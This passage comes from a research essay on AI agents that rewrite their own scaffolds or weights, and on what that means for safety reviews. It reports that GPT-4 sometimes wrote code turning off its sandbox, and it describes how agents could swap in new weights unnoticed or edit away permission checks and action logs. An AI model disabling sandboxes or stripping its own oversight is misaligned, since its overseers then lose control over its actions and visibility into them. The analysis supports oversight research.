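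| | What prompts a review | Do the tests use strong scaffolds? | Does a later scaffold change count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The calendar, a significantly more capable release, or a significantly riskier internal model | The policy does not specify | Unclear for a model already analysed, but gains can count towards the research threshold |
| Google, April 2026 | First external release, or a material gain in a later version | Yes, where appropriate | Routine checks for gains follow post-training, though Google may test more often |
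| OpenAI, April 2025 | Deployment, with tests during development as well | It aims to measure the full extent of a model's abilities | It can help a system reach the self-improvement thresholds |
| EU code, 2025 | Release, a material change, or the calendar for the most capable models | Yes, to match expected use | Yes, if it undermines the case for accepting the risk |

The claim that reviews depend mostly on training is therefore too strong. Only Google ties its routine checks for new capabilities to post-training, and the EU code explicitly takes changes in tools into account. A more accurate criticism is that these rules usually take effect only once a company knows that a system has become more capable or more dangerous. They seldom require a check immediately after a scaffold rewrite, so the agent in the timeline above could run for months before anyone found out.

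At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries issued a statement proposing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. The statement does not distinguish between code and weights, so it covers an agent that rewrites its scaffold as well as one that trains its successor.

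The proposed limit leaves open how specific the approval must be. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, researchers approved a search of 80 iterations but not each edit. If approval of the whole search is enough, the experiment stayed within the limit. If every edit needs approval, the experiment exceeded the limit, and so does a coding agent that saves a useful note to its own memory without asking.

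### Testing with strong scaffolds

One reply to the whole argument is that developers can deal with new scaffolds before anyone builds them. They can test a model in the best scaffold available and act well before it reaches a dangerous level. Let $s$ be the model's score in that test, $g$ the largest gain that a better scaffold could bring before the next review, and $T$ the score at which the system would become dangerous. The January assessment is still good enough in July if

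$$s + g < T$$

A stronger test scaffold gives a more realistic $s$ and usually leaves less room for improvement. A safety margin allows for whatever gain remains.

Suppose evaluators consider a score of 60% on some test dangerous and set an alert at 45% to leave a margin. In January they test the model in a simple scaffold and it scores 20%, so they see no cause for concern. In March the agent rewrites its scaffold and would now score 50%, which is above the alert level, but nobody runs the test again until the next review. If the evaluators had used a scaffold in January that brought the score to about 50%, the alert would have gone off before the agent rewrote itself.

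The Darwin Gödel Machine's results suggest that evaluators could anticipate gains from self-modification by testing models with strong existing scaffolds. Its best agent only roughly matched one that people had already designed, so testing a comparable model with a scaffold that good would probably have revealed most of the gain.

A 15-point margin is less certain to be enough in other cases. The hyperagent that started from a human-designed grading program gained only four points, and the Mendel Gödel Machine gained ten on SWE-bench tasks but more than 42 on Polyglot tasks. Experts might have built a better starting agent for Polyglot, but evaluators would have had to know that in advance.

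Anthropic's experience also shows how hard it is to choose a margin. The first version of its policy, in 2023, included a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with informal estimates of how further research would affect a model's capabilities because, it said, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer size confidently.

Testing with strong scaffolds also does not solve the problem of editable checks. It can show how capable a model might become, but not whether a later rewrite will remove an instruction to ask before deleting files or disable the code that records the agent's actions. An agent could make either change without improving its score on any test of dangerous capabilities.

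### The cost of a broad rule

Requiring a full safety review after every scaffold change would close the gap, but most of those reviews would be of ordinary maintenance. *SIA* observes that systems that rewrite their scaffolds mainly make routine software improvements, such as reading the model's output correctly or retrying after an error. Human programmers make the same kinds of changes all the time. *Audit the Scaffold* acknowledges that monitoring for growth in an agent's reachable set would produce false alarms, because an agent can gain new abilities while its overall progress slows down.

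A less demanding rule would require a short test after every change and a full review only if the score rose noticeably. Google already does something similar after post-training, when it may use lighter versions of its evaluations to confirm that a model is still below its thresholds. The test would have to compare each new version with the last one that had a full review. If it compared each version only with the one before, ten changes that added two points each would raise the score by 20 points without triggering a review that required a five-point rise.

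Short tests are also unreliable. Suppose an agent solves about half of the tasks in a large collection, and its developer tests it on 60 of them, chosen at random, after each of 40 edits a month. Even if no edit has any effect, the agent will score at least five percentage points above its usual level in about a quarter of the tests by chance. If each of those scores triggered a review, the developer would carry out about ten unnecessary reviews a month. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of about $350 for 60 tasks, the tests would cost $14,000 a month. With 1,000 tasks per test, false alarms would almost disappear, but the monthly cost would rise to about $233,000. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a small one might stop improving its agent or stop reporting its changes.

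A developer could reduce the work of testing and approval by testing edits in batches, or by requiring approval only for changes that no person directed. It could also treat the agent's checks separately from the rest of the scaffold, and require a person's approval for any edit to permissions, logs or the scoring program, even if the edit had no effect on the score. Few routine edits should involve those files, so reviewers could closely examine each edit that did.

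## The case that code and weights cannot be kept apart

A rule about scaffold edits works only if someone can tell those edits apart from changes to the weights. A third view of self-improvement is that this distinction is clear in theory but fails in practice. An agent that can only edit files may still end up running on different weights, and since November 2026 researchers have reported language models editing weights much as they edit code.

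### How a file edit can change the model

Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged in their 2023 ethics statement that later systems could plausibly bring fine-tuning services into the improvement loop, which is the shortest route from changing code to changing weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a fairly small set of examples. The customer uploads the examples, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them and gives the customer the new copy's name.

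The coding agent from the first section could use such a service in three steps:

1. It writes a script that collects its successful fixes from its logs.
2. The script sends them to the fine-tuning service.
3. The agent replaces the old model name in its configuration file with the new one.

The last step changes one line of text, so a reviewer comparing the two versions of the file would see only a different model name, even though every later reply would come from different weights. An agent without network access or a way to pay could not do this, so the separation between code and weights depends on the agent's permissions.

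An agent can get new weights without training or editing any. If a provider releases a stronger model, the agent can switch to it with a one-line edit to its scaffold. The provider can also put a new version behind an old name, which replaces the model without any change to the scaffold.

### Code that speeds up training

An agent can also affect the weights of models that haven't been trained yet. AlphaEvolve, the program-improving agent that Weng describes, uses Gemini models whose weights stay fixed. In May 2025 its developer, Google DeepMind, reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the operation had taken up about a twentieth of the training time.

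AlphaEvolve therefore helped to produce successors to the models it runs on without changing any weights itself. The effect was small, since a 100-day training run would finish one day sooner. Faster multiplication also gives essentially the same result as slower multiplication, so this kind of change affects the speed of progress more than what the next model is like.

Agents inside AI companies have a wider influence. Anthropic relies on AI for most of its new code. Several other leading developers report the same, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organization RAND. When that code prepares training data or runs the training, the agents that wrote it help determine the next model's weights.

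The share of code that agents write is a poor measure of this influence, because it includes both buttons on a website and changes to the training procedure. Agents' code does affect the weights, but people still choose what to train. Sarma and colleagues find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

### Text that becomes training data

SEAL, a system that Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT presented in June 2025, removes people from one more step. When a user gives the model new information, the model writes several versions of study material, called self-edits. According to MIT News, the system applies each self-edit to see which improves the model's performance most. The model also learns from these trials to write better material for its own training.

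The model only produces text, just as it does when the coding agent writes a note to its own memory. The improvement is code-level if the surrounding program inserts that text into the next prompt, and weight-level if the program uses it for training. A developer could switch from one to the other without changing anything the model writes.

### Editing weights directly

SEAL still relies on a training procedure to turn text into weights. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which one language model changed another's weights without any training. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has only 0.8 billion weights.

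IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, describes the fault that Astra had to repair. In 85 of the first 96 test answers, the small model repeated itself until it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens, the fragments in which a model produces text. Astra could read and change the weights in Python, and could run the small model on practice problems for up to 50 rounds. It traced the repetition to two of the model's layers and weakened the signal there. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), a later paper that built on the study, records that the edit changed 64 columns of one matrix in each of layers 15 and 19, a total of 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the model.

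| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (simpler mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers cut off at the limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The last row probably explains most of the gain in mathematics. The model could already solve many of the problems but rarely reached the end of an answer. When Astra worked on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that seldom repeated itself, the MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) also cites a critic's finding that the Qwen gain shrinks sharply when the model generates answers with other settings.

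Others doubt that the skill is general. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) gave several models 42 tasks in reading, repairing and writing weights, and concluded that the best agents cannot yet patch language models. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that raises a score may come from search rather than understanding. The edited models were also thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*.

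Even so, the repair shows how little the choice between code and weights can mean. A scaffold could watch for repeated sentences, stop the call and try again, which would probably recover some of the same gain with the model frozen. In one case the two kinds of change are exactly equivalent. A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the program that runs it chooses among the tokens with probability

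$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a number in the scaffold's settings file that controls how varied the choice is. In a typical model, doubling every weight in the final layer doubles every $z_i$, which has the same effect as halving $T$ in the settings file.

### A model that edits itself

Astra edited a different model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could edit itself. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, a copy of its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a Python workspace with training functions blocked. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session to test its edits. The researchers also blocked edits that would only imitate a change of temperature.

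One session shows how the model worked. Many of its answers ran out of tokens, so it compared its internal activity on 20 answers that finished with its activity on 20 that did not. The difference between the two averages gave a direction $u$, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. The model then edited two matrices in one of its early layers by the rule

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

This reduces the contribution of the matrix $W$ along $u$ by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

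In a second version of the experiment, the software tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions and submitted an edit in three. The best edit raised accuracy to 63.8% by adding 0.5 to one group of settings in many of the model's layers. Smaller models in the same family did worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion-weight model withdrew its edits, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

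Fan and colleagues present this as a necessary step towards recursive self-improvement, but their experiment was not recursive. Every session started from the original weights, so no edited model went on to edit itself and the gains did not accumulate. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication by 26 November and noted that the evidence for self-improvement comes from one model family and mathematics problems.

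Goworek and colleagues doubt that weight editing will drive recursive self-improvement, because running a frontier model as the editor might cost more than training a small network from scratch. The sessions behind the largest gains in Fan's experiment took a few hours each on one graphics processor, which weakens the objection for models of that size. But repairing one fault for a gain of 6.6 points is far from a process that could replace training.

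### Programs stored as weights

The overlap between code and weights is clearest when a model writes a whole network. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the part of the MIT study in which Astra writes networks that play simple video games. Astra received a game's source code and wrote the weights in a single reply, without tools. Its networks for Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play, scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts, compared with 517 in the original study.

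These networks don't look like trained ones. Astra set all but 815 of the 20,486 weights in the MIT post's Breakout network to zero. Some units calculate where the ball will land, and others move the paddle there. When Goworek and colleagues asked two models to translate the network into Python, both produced programs that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with unpublished games, and describes what the models write as "programs in network form".

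An agent could therefore store the same rule as a Python tool or as weights. A policy that restricted only one would leave the other open. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) shows how this might work inside a language model. A coding agent added parts to a small model that each stayed inactive until a particular kind of input triggered them. The additions gave the model specific abilities but did not improve it in general.

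This works only for skills that someone can write down as a program. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, its attempts averaged about 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%, and ordinary training gave 97%. Many of the skills that make a language model useful are closer to recognizing digits than to playing Breakout, and for those skills writing code is still different from training weights.

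### Other places to draw the line

If the boundary between code and weights is this easy to cross, a different boundary might be more useful. Three cases help compare the options: an agent that edits only its prompts, the Darwin Gödel Machine, and a laboratory whose agents help train its next model.

Sarma and colleagues introduce a taxonomy of activities related to recursive self-improvement, and their findings suggest two possible tests. The first is whether a system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors, and the second is what it can access. Research agents inside a laboratory can reach its most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of one could subtly influence future systems.

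People could also draw the line at human approval. According to The Rio Times, Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every model that has modified itself. The table shows each test applied to the three cases.

| Test | Prompt-editing agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the weights change? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the system design its successor? | Only its next prompt | Yes, if a new scaffold counts | Not by itself, as far as laboratories have disclosed |
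| Can it reach a laboratory's sensitive code, data and models? | Usually not | Not in the experiment | Yes |
| Does a person approve every change? | Often not | No, only the search as a whole | It depends on the laboratory |

The test of whether a system designs its own successors still depends on the distinction between code and weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents wrote modified copies of themselves, so the claim that no disclosed system designs its own successors is true only if a successor must be a new model. Whether a system sets a research agenda is a clearer test. People chose the goals in all three cases, so none of them clearly meets it. This test would therefore identify a future danger but would not help rank present systems.

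A prompt-editing agent that runs overnight without supervision fails the approval test, while a laboratory whose staff review every change to the training code passes, even though the laboratory's work could have far larger effects. Approval affects how likely people are to catch a mistake, but the damage from an uncaught mistake depends partly on access. A developer deciding where to put its strongest safeguards would need to consider both approval and access.

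In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson tries to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations need stronger safeguards. Judging whole configurations, meaning a model together with its scaffold and permissions, would handle the routes from code to weights better than judging files one at a time. The prompt-editing agent is a mild case if it can change nothing else, but with a budget for a fine-tuning service it could replace its own model. The Darwin Gödel Machine would change category in the same way if its agents could run training scripts, as its designers envisaged for later versions. The laboratory would need the strongest safeguards if its agents could start a training run without a person's approval.

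Editable permissions would undermine this test, as they do other checks, because a classification made on Monday could be wrong by Tuesday.

### If the crossing is visible

The distinction between changing code and changing weights can be useful even when a system does both, provided that someone notices when the weights change. A developer could let an agent edit its scaffold freely but test the whole system again whenever its weights changed. If the model is on the developer's own machines, the developer can easily detect a change by calculating a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that in practice changes if even one weight does. This would detect an edit to 0.016% of the weights as easily as a complete retraining.

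Looking for training runs would be less reliable. Fan's model only ran itself and changed numbers in a file, so its sessions would look much like ordinary use to anyone monitoring computing activity. A customer who uses a model through a company's servers cannot check the fingerprint and has to trust the company to announce changes. The company can see every fine-tuning order.

A fingerprint also doesn't show what an edit did. Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could find out by reading the weights. They trained small language models to produce gibberish when a certain keyword appeared, then showed Astra a poisoned model and a clean one and asked which was poisoned. When the poisoned model had been trained separately from the start, Astra was right in all 10 attempts. When it was the clean model with a little harmful training added at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10, and random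 guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. Astra never found the keyword. A system that edits itself resembles the harder case because most of its weights change little or not at all, so its developer would have to run new tests to learn what the edit did.

Fully testing a model after every weight update would be expensive if the updates were constant. A system like SEAL could change its weights every time a user gave it new information, so its developer would have to either run short tests on each update or test updates in batches, as with frequent scaffold edits.

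In the laboratory's case, a new model is easy to notice, and developers' safety policies already call for tests when one appears. But outsiders cannot tell from its fingerprint how much of the work agents did or how much sooner the model arrived because of them. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting of the share of research that developers have automated, the computing power they use for AI-directed experiments, or how far improvements come from AI-generated ideas.

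## How far a new scaffold can carry an unchanged model

A developer who retests an agent only when its weights change assumes that the same weights can't do much more in a new scaffold. The disagreement between the views in the last three sections starts with this assumption. An agent that rewrites only its scaffold needs little more attention than other software if scaffold gains are small or soon run out. But if the gains are large and continue, tests of the old scaffold will poorly predict what the agent can do a few months later.

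### Why gains in a score must shrink

Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Bob Suh and Ryan Fortin, who work at the software company OnCorps, approach the question with a short proof in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. They score an agent's work from 0 to 1 and let the agent revise it over many rounds, assuming that each round raises the score on average. If $V_0$ is the starting score and $\eta_t$ the average gain in round $t$, then

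$$V_0 + \eta_1 + \eta_2 + \dots + \eta_T \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t \le 1 - V_0$$

for any number of rounds $T$. An agent that starts at 0.4 can therefore gain at most 0.6 in total, however long it runs. No more than 6 rounds can bring a gain of 0.1, and no more than 60 can bring a gain of 0.01, so the gains must eventually approach zero. The proof gives no date for this. An agent could make tiny gains for 500 rounds and then a large one.

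The limit of 1 comes from the scoring scale. An agent may level off much lower, because it can't score higher than the best result in its reachable set. If that result scores $B$, the total gain is at most $B - V_0$, and this limit rises if the set grows to include a better result.

The testing script from an earlier section, which let an agent confirm correct patches it used to discard, shows how that could happen. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the agent has fixed 18 of 100 bugs and can fix at most 50 with its original tools. In each round, it fixes half of the remaining bugs that it is able to fix. After round 3 it writes the script, which raises that limit to 70.

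| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most bugs it could ever fix | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Bugs fixed in this round | 16 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Total fixed | 34 | 42 | 46 | 58 | 64 | 67 |

In rounds 4 to 6, the agent makes 21 more fixes with the same weights, because it keeps the script and reuses it every time. Extrapolating from its gains through round 3 would have suggested at most 4 more. After round 6, its gains shrink again until it finds another tool that lets it fix more.

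The proof establishes only that gains shrink while the limit stays fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a rewritten scaffold can enlarge the reachable set and that there is a final ceiling, a best score that a frozen model can't exceed in any scaffold it can build. They verified their algebra with a proof-checking program, but they acknowledge that the program could not verify these assumptions and that nobody has measured either one.

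The first assumption is plausible but hard to test, because a scaffold that searches the set better can look the same as one that enlarges it. For example, writing a new test is ordinary reasoning about code, but running it may let the agent confirm patches it couldn't confirm before. The researchers say they have no rule for deciding when an action enlarges the set.

A score can also level off while ability keeps growing. Suppose an agent that can handle tasks of up to $h$ hours scores $h/(h+1)$ on a benchmark. As the agent progresses from 1 hour to 10, 100 and 1,000, its score rises from 50% to 91%, 99% and 99.9%. The proof doesn't apply to measures with no maximum, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still expect gains on such measures to fade, partly because an agent that keeps working against the same tests will start to overfit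 to them, but this is an informal argument.

### Whether a distant ceiling makes an agent safe

A final limit on what a frozen model can do offers little protection if that limit is very high, and it could be. A processor's circuits never change after it leaves the factory, yet it can run any program that fits in its memory. A frozen model is similar if it has files to write in and a loop that keeps calling it. It can read its notes, carry out one step, save the result and continue for as long as someone pays for the calls.

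The model also doesn't have to do all the work itself. A language model that plays chess badly may be able to write a chess engine that plays well, and the quality of play then depends on the engine and the computer. The limit on what such an agent can do depends on which programs it can find and check. One of those programs might train a new model, which the agent could call as a tool without changing its own weights. It is unclear whether a useful limit would remain then.

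In practice, errors limit long computations. If a model gets 99.9% of its steps right and a single mistake ruins the job, a 1,000-step job succeeds 37% of the time and a 10,000-step job almost never does. If the agent added a check to its scaffold that caught 99% of mistakes and let it redo those steps, the 10,000-step job would succeed about 90% of the time, even though the model would still make mistakes at the same rate. Many tasks have no check that reliable, and this may limit current agents more than their weights do. But it is a limit of the scaffold, so better scaffolds could relax it.

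Without a measured ceiling for any model, a developer can't cite one as evidence that an agent is safe.

### Levelling off in practice

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* tested two Claude models on 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, using a deliberately simple coding scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. Each model had up to four rounds to fix an issue, and the researchers varied what it learned about its previous attempt. They repeated every combination five times, for 1,650 runs in all, and ran the project's own tests after each round. The table shows the average gain over the best score so far.

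| | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet (stronger) | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (weaker) | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

Each of the stronger model's gains was about 43% as large as the one before. If that continued, all later rounds together would add only about 0.02. But the weaker model's last two gains were nearly equal, so it would be unwise to project either series from three numbers.

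Gains can also shrink because fewer tasks remain. If an agent had a constant 30% chance of fixing each unsolved task, it would fix 30% of all tasks in the first round, 21% in the second and 15% in the third. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the remaining tasks were harder. In a set of 275 of their runs with the stronger model, 113 still had room to improve in the second round and 49 in the fourth. Dividing each round's gain by the share of runs that could still improve gives a roughly corrected gain of about 0.38 per unfinished run in the second round and 0.16 in the fourth, so the shrinking number of tasks explains only part of the decline.

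A more basic limit is that the agents never rewrote their scaffold during these runs. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model keeps revising its work with the same tools, but it can't show whether new tools would make the gains resume. The choice of model made a large difference. Under the benchmark's usual standard, which requires every relevant test to pass, the stronger model solved 71% to 75% of the tasks and the weaker one 29% to 38%. The kind of feedback made no detectable difference, although the experiment was too small to rule one out.

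Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that adding more agents cannot raise the ceiling, because the best of several answers is only as good as the best answer any one agent could give. That is true of the highest score on a single task, but not of the number of tasks solved. If one agent can fix only database bugs and another only display bugs, choosing the better answer each time fixes both kinds. In their experiment the agents were too alike for this to help much. At least half of the 30 agents failed 23 of the 55 tasks, and some tasks defeated all of them.

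Their other data come from 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at an enterprise software company. In a typical session, each commit, or saved set of changes, altered about 77% as many lines as the one before. This decline may not mean that improvement was levelling off, because 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools show the same pattern, at 86%. Programmers probably make the big changes first and polish afterwards, and agents may do so too. Changed lines are also a poor measure of improvement, since a one-line fix can be worth more than a thousand lines of new code.

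An experiment that could settle more of this would keep the model fixed and give it progressively more capable scaffolds. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose four:

- The agent has no tools.
- It can run tests.
- It can also search the code.
- It can write tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

Each version would attempt the same tasks and complete every round, even after a success. The researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If the reachable set can grow, coverage should level off higher with the richer scaffolds, and in the last version it might later rise again. If coverage were the same in every version, the hypothesis would be wrong for these scaffolds.

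They have not run this experiment. Even if someone does, coverage will be an imperfect substitute for the reachable set, because an agent that solves a task once in 1,000 tries will probably fail it 100 times in a row.

### How large the gains have been

Other researchers have compared scaffolds on a fixed model without testing this theory. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to put the gains on a common scale. It reviewed published "post-training enhancements" and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The review covered fine-tuning, which changes weights, and included no original experiments, so it gives only a loose idea of what scaffolds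 alone could do at the time.

More recent comparisons can separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench tasks. The best and worst scaffolds were 19.4 percentage points apart when they ran the same model, and the best and worst Claude models were 22.8 points apart when they ran in the same scaffold. By this measure, the choice of scaffold matters almost as much as the choice of model, but each gap depends on which weak entries happened to be among the published scores.

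METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between two commercial coding products and the general-purpose scaffolds that METR uses in its own tests. METR compared them by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It recalculated the results many times from random samples of its data. Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of these samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5% of them with GPT-5.

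The test may have held the products back in some ways. Developers built them to work alongside a person, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help when there was no user. METR also suspected that small changes to its version of the products would help moderately. But giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

The time horizons of new models have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), so a scaffold that doubled the time horizon would be worth a little over four months of model progress. Neither commercial product produced a detectable gain, although the comparison could have missed a moderate one.

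These findings are consistent if the gain depends mainly on how good the starting scaffold is. Moving a model from a poor scaffold to a good one can add tens of points, but swapping one good scaffold for another often adds little. The Darwin Gödel Machine follows the same pattern. It far surpassed its simple starting agent but only roughly matched a scaffold that people had already built.

Large gains are still possible where nobody has tuned the scaffold to the work. *Self-Harness* (2026), a fuller account of the system that Weng describes, reports improvements in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest was on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps. The open model GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0% there with the same weights, tools and budget. In all nine, the agent also improved on tasks that the system had not used to propose edits. Those tasks were not a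 fully independent test, because the system used them to decide which edits to keep.

How much a scaffold helps also depends on the type of work. Hu and colleagues ran ten open models in a simple scaffold and a complex one. The complex scaffold mainly helped weaker models when the task was to repair known issues, but only the more capable models could make good use of it when they had to build a whole software project or complete more open-ended tasks. A benchmark of bug repairs may therefore understate what a strong model could gain from a scaffold for longer work. Two common additions, compressing the agent's history and adding general-purpose helper agents, could each lower results on building projects.

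### Which models write better scaffolds, and which benefit

To improve itself, a model has to write a useful change and then benefit from it. Lin, Wu and colleagues tested these abilities separately in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026). One model studied records of an agent's work and wrote updates to the agent's scaffold, mostly reusable instructions called skills. Another model then worked with the updated scaffold.

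It made little difference which model wrote the updates. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst writers' updates differed by at most 3.1 points. On one of them, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced a larger gain than Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, an Opus agent failed to filter a stream of data and scored 0.67. It scored 1.0 with a skill written by either model, and the two skills prescribed the same steps.

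The results depended heavily on which model did the work. The table shows SWE-bench Verified results using the best updates for each model. The final column is calculated from the other two.

| Model doing the work | Starting score | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 points | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 points | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 points | 21% |
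| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 points | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 points | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 points | 10% |

Models of middling ability benefited most. The weakest often failed to use what the scaffold provided. On another benchmark, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its runs and followed it in 14% of those, while Opus loaded one in 96% and followed it in 76% of those. Lin and colleagues attribute the strongest models' small gains to a lack of room for improvement. This can't be the whole explanation, because Opus still failed a quarter of the tasks and the updates removed only a tenth of those failures. The skills may have contained mostly advice that Opus did not need.

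Other experiments cast doubt on whether weak models can write every kind of update. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), a model had to read 60 records from five kinds of work and then rewrite its own scaffold code, which took effect without being tested. The stronger model in each family gained more. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weaker ones, ended 9.23 points below its starting score. Its scaffold was deleting information that the model needed, which made its runs longer. The model attributed the longer runs to repeated useless attempts and deleted even more.

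*Harness-Zero* (2026) describes a similar limit in a system where a second copy of the model reviews each step before the first carries it out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1 point higher with this system than with an automatically improved scaffold made of ordinary code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 4 points higher, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 12 points lower. Qwen replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good. A weak model may be able to write down a useful procedure after seeing a failure but be unable to redesign a program or judge work in progress.

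Compounding requires each improvement to help the system find the next one. If updates from very different models are about equally useful, an agent gains little by getting better at writing them. That seems to be the case for short written skills. Code is more promising, because stronger models gained more from rewriting it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did better when improved agents made the edits. But a one-time gain from a better editor is not acceleration, and the hyperagents' improved editing mostly saved time. None of these results shows gains growing from one round to the next.

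### When the next model arrives

An improved scaffold is more useful if it also improves later models. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a scaffold evolved around a fairly weak Qwen model raised that model's average success from 29.2% to 78.0%. The same scaffold raised the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 84.4% to 93.6%. Gemini gained fewer points, but the scaffold removed 59% of its failures, compared with 69% of Qwen's.

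Gemini also made fuller use of the scaffold, using a procedure for specialized calculations in 94.2% of its runs, compared with 30.8% for the Qwen model, for which the procedure had been developed. However, both models worked on the tasks the scaffold had been fitted to. The result shows that gains can survive a change of model, but not that they would also survive a change of tasks.

Written aids help some models more than others. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) reports that one skill improved frontier models but had no effect on weak ones or made them worse, even though it contained the requirements they violated. The remedy was to rewrite the skill for the weaker model. A company that moves its agent to a cheaper model could therefore lose the gains its skills had provided.

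A more capable model can also make parts of a scaffold redundant. Hu and colleagues found that replacing a simple scaffold with the more advanced OpenHands added 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 with a stronger model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains that the parts that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, tend to become unnecessary as models improve. Stronger models can also use more ambitious scaffolds. Any model still needs some scaffold for a task longer than the text it can take in at once.

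If developers train a scaffold's gains into the next model, as Weng expects them to do with many improvements, those gains can outlast the scaffold. They are then changes to the model, and only then would a review that starts when training ends cover them.

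## What experiments show about safety when agents rewrite themselves

A developer who retests an agent only after the next training run assumes that the agent stays safe while its scaffold changes. Since 2023, several research groups have studied how limits, refusals and permission checks are affected when AI systems rewrite prompts, memory or code. Safety often declined even though the model's weights did not change. These experiments also give some evidence about which safeguards work, and studies of software teams indicate how much AI-written code people check.

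### Limits that the Self-Taught Optimizer dropped

STOP can run the code it generates in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can do. Zelikman and colleagues tested how often GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 would write code that turned the sandbox off. They had each model write 10,000 improvements to the seed improver, searched the text for simple signs that the sandbox was off, and repeated the test with a written warning not to change the sandbox setting.

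| | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

The warning did not lower the rate for either model, and the slight increases could easily be due to chance. Comments in the generated code about removing the sandbox gave efficiency or something similar as the reason. The experiment counted proposals, so it does not show how many would have survived selection. A simple text search can also miss less obvious ways around a sandbox or flag harmless code.

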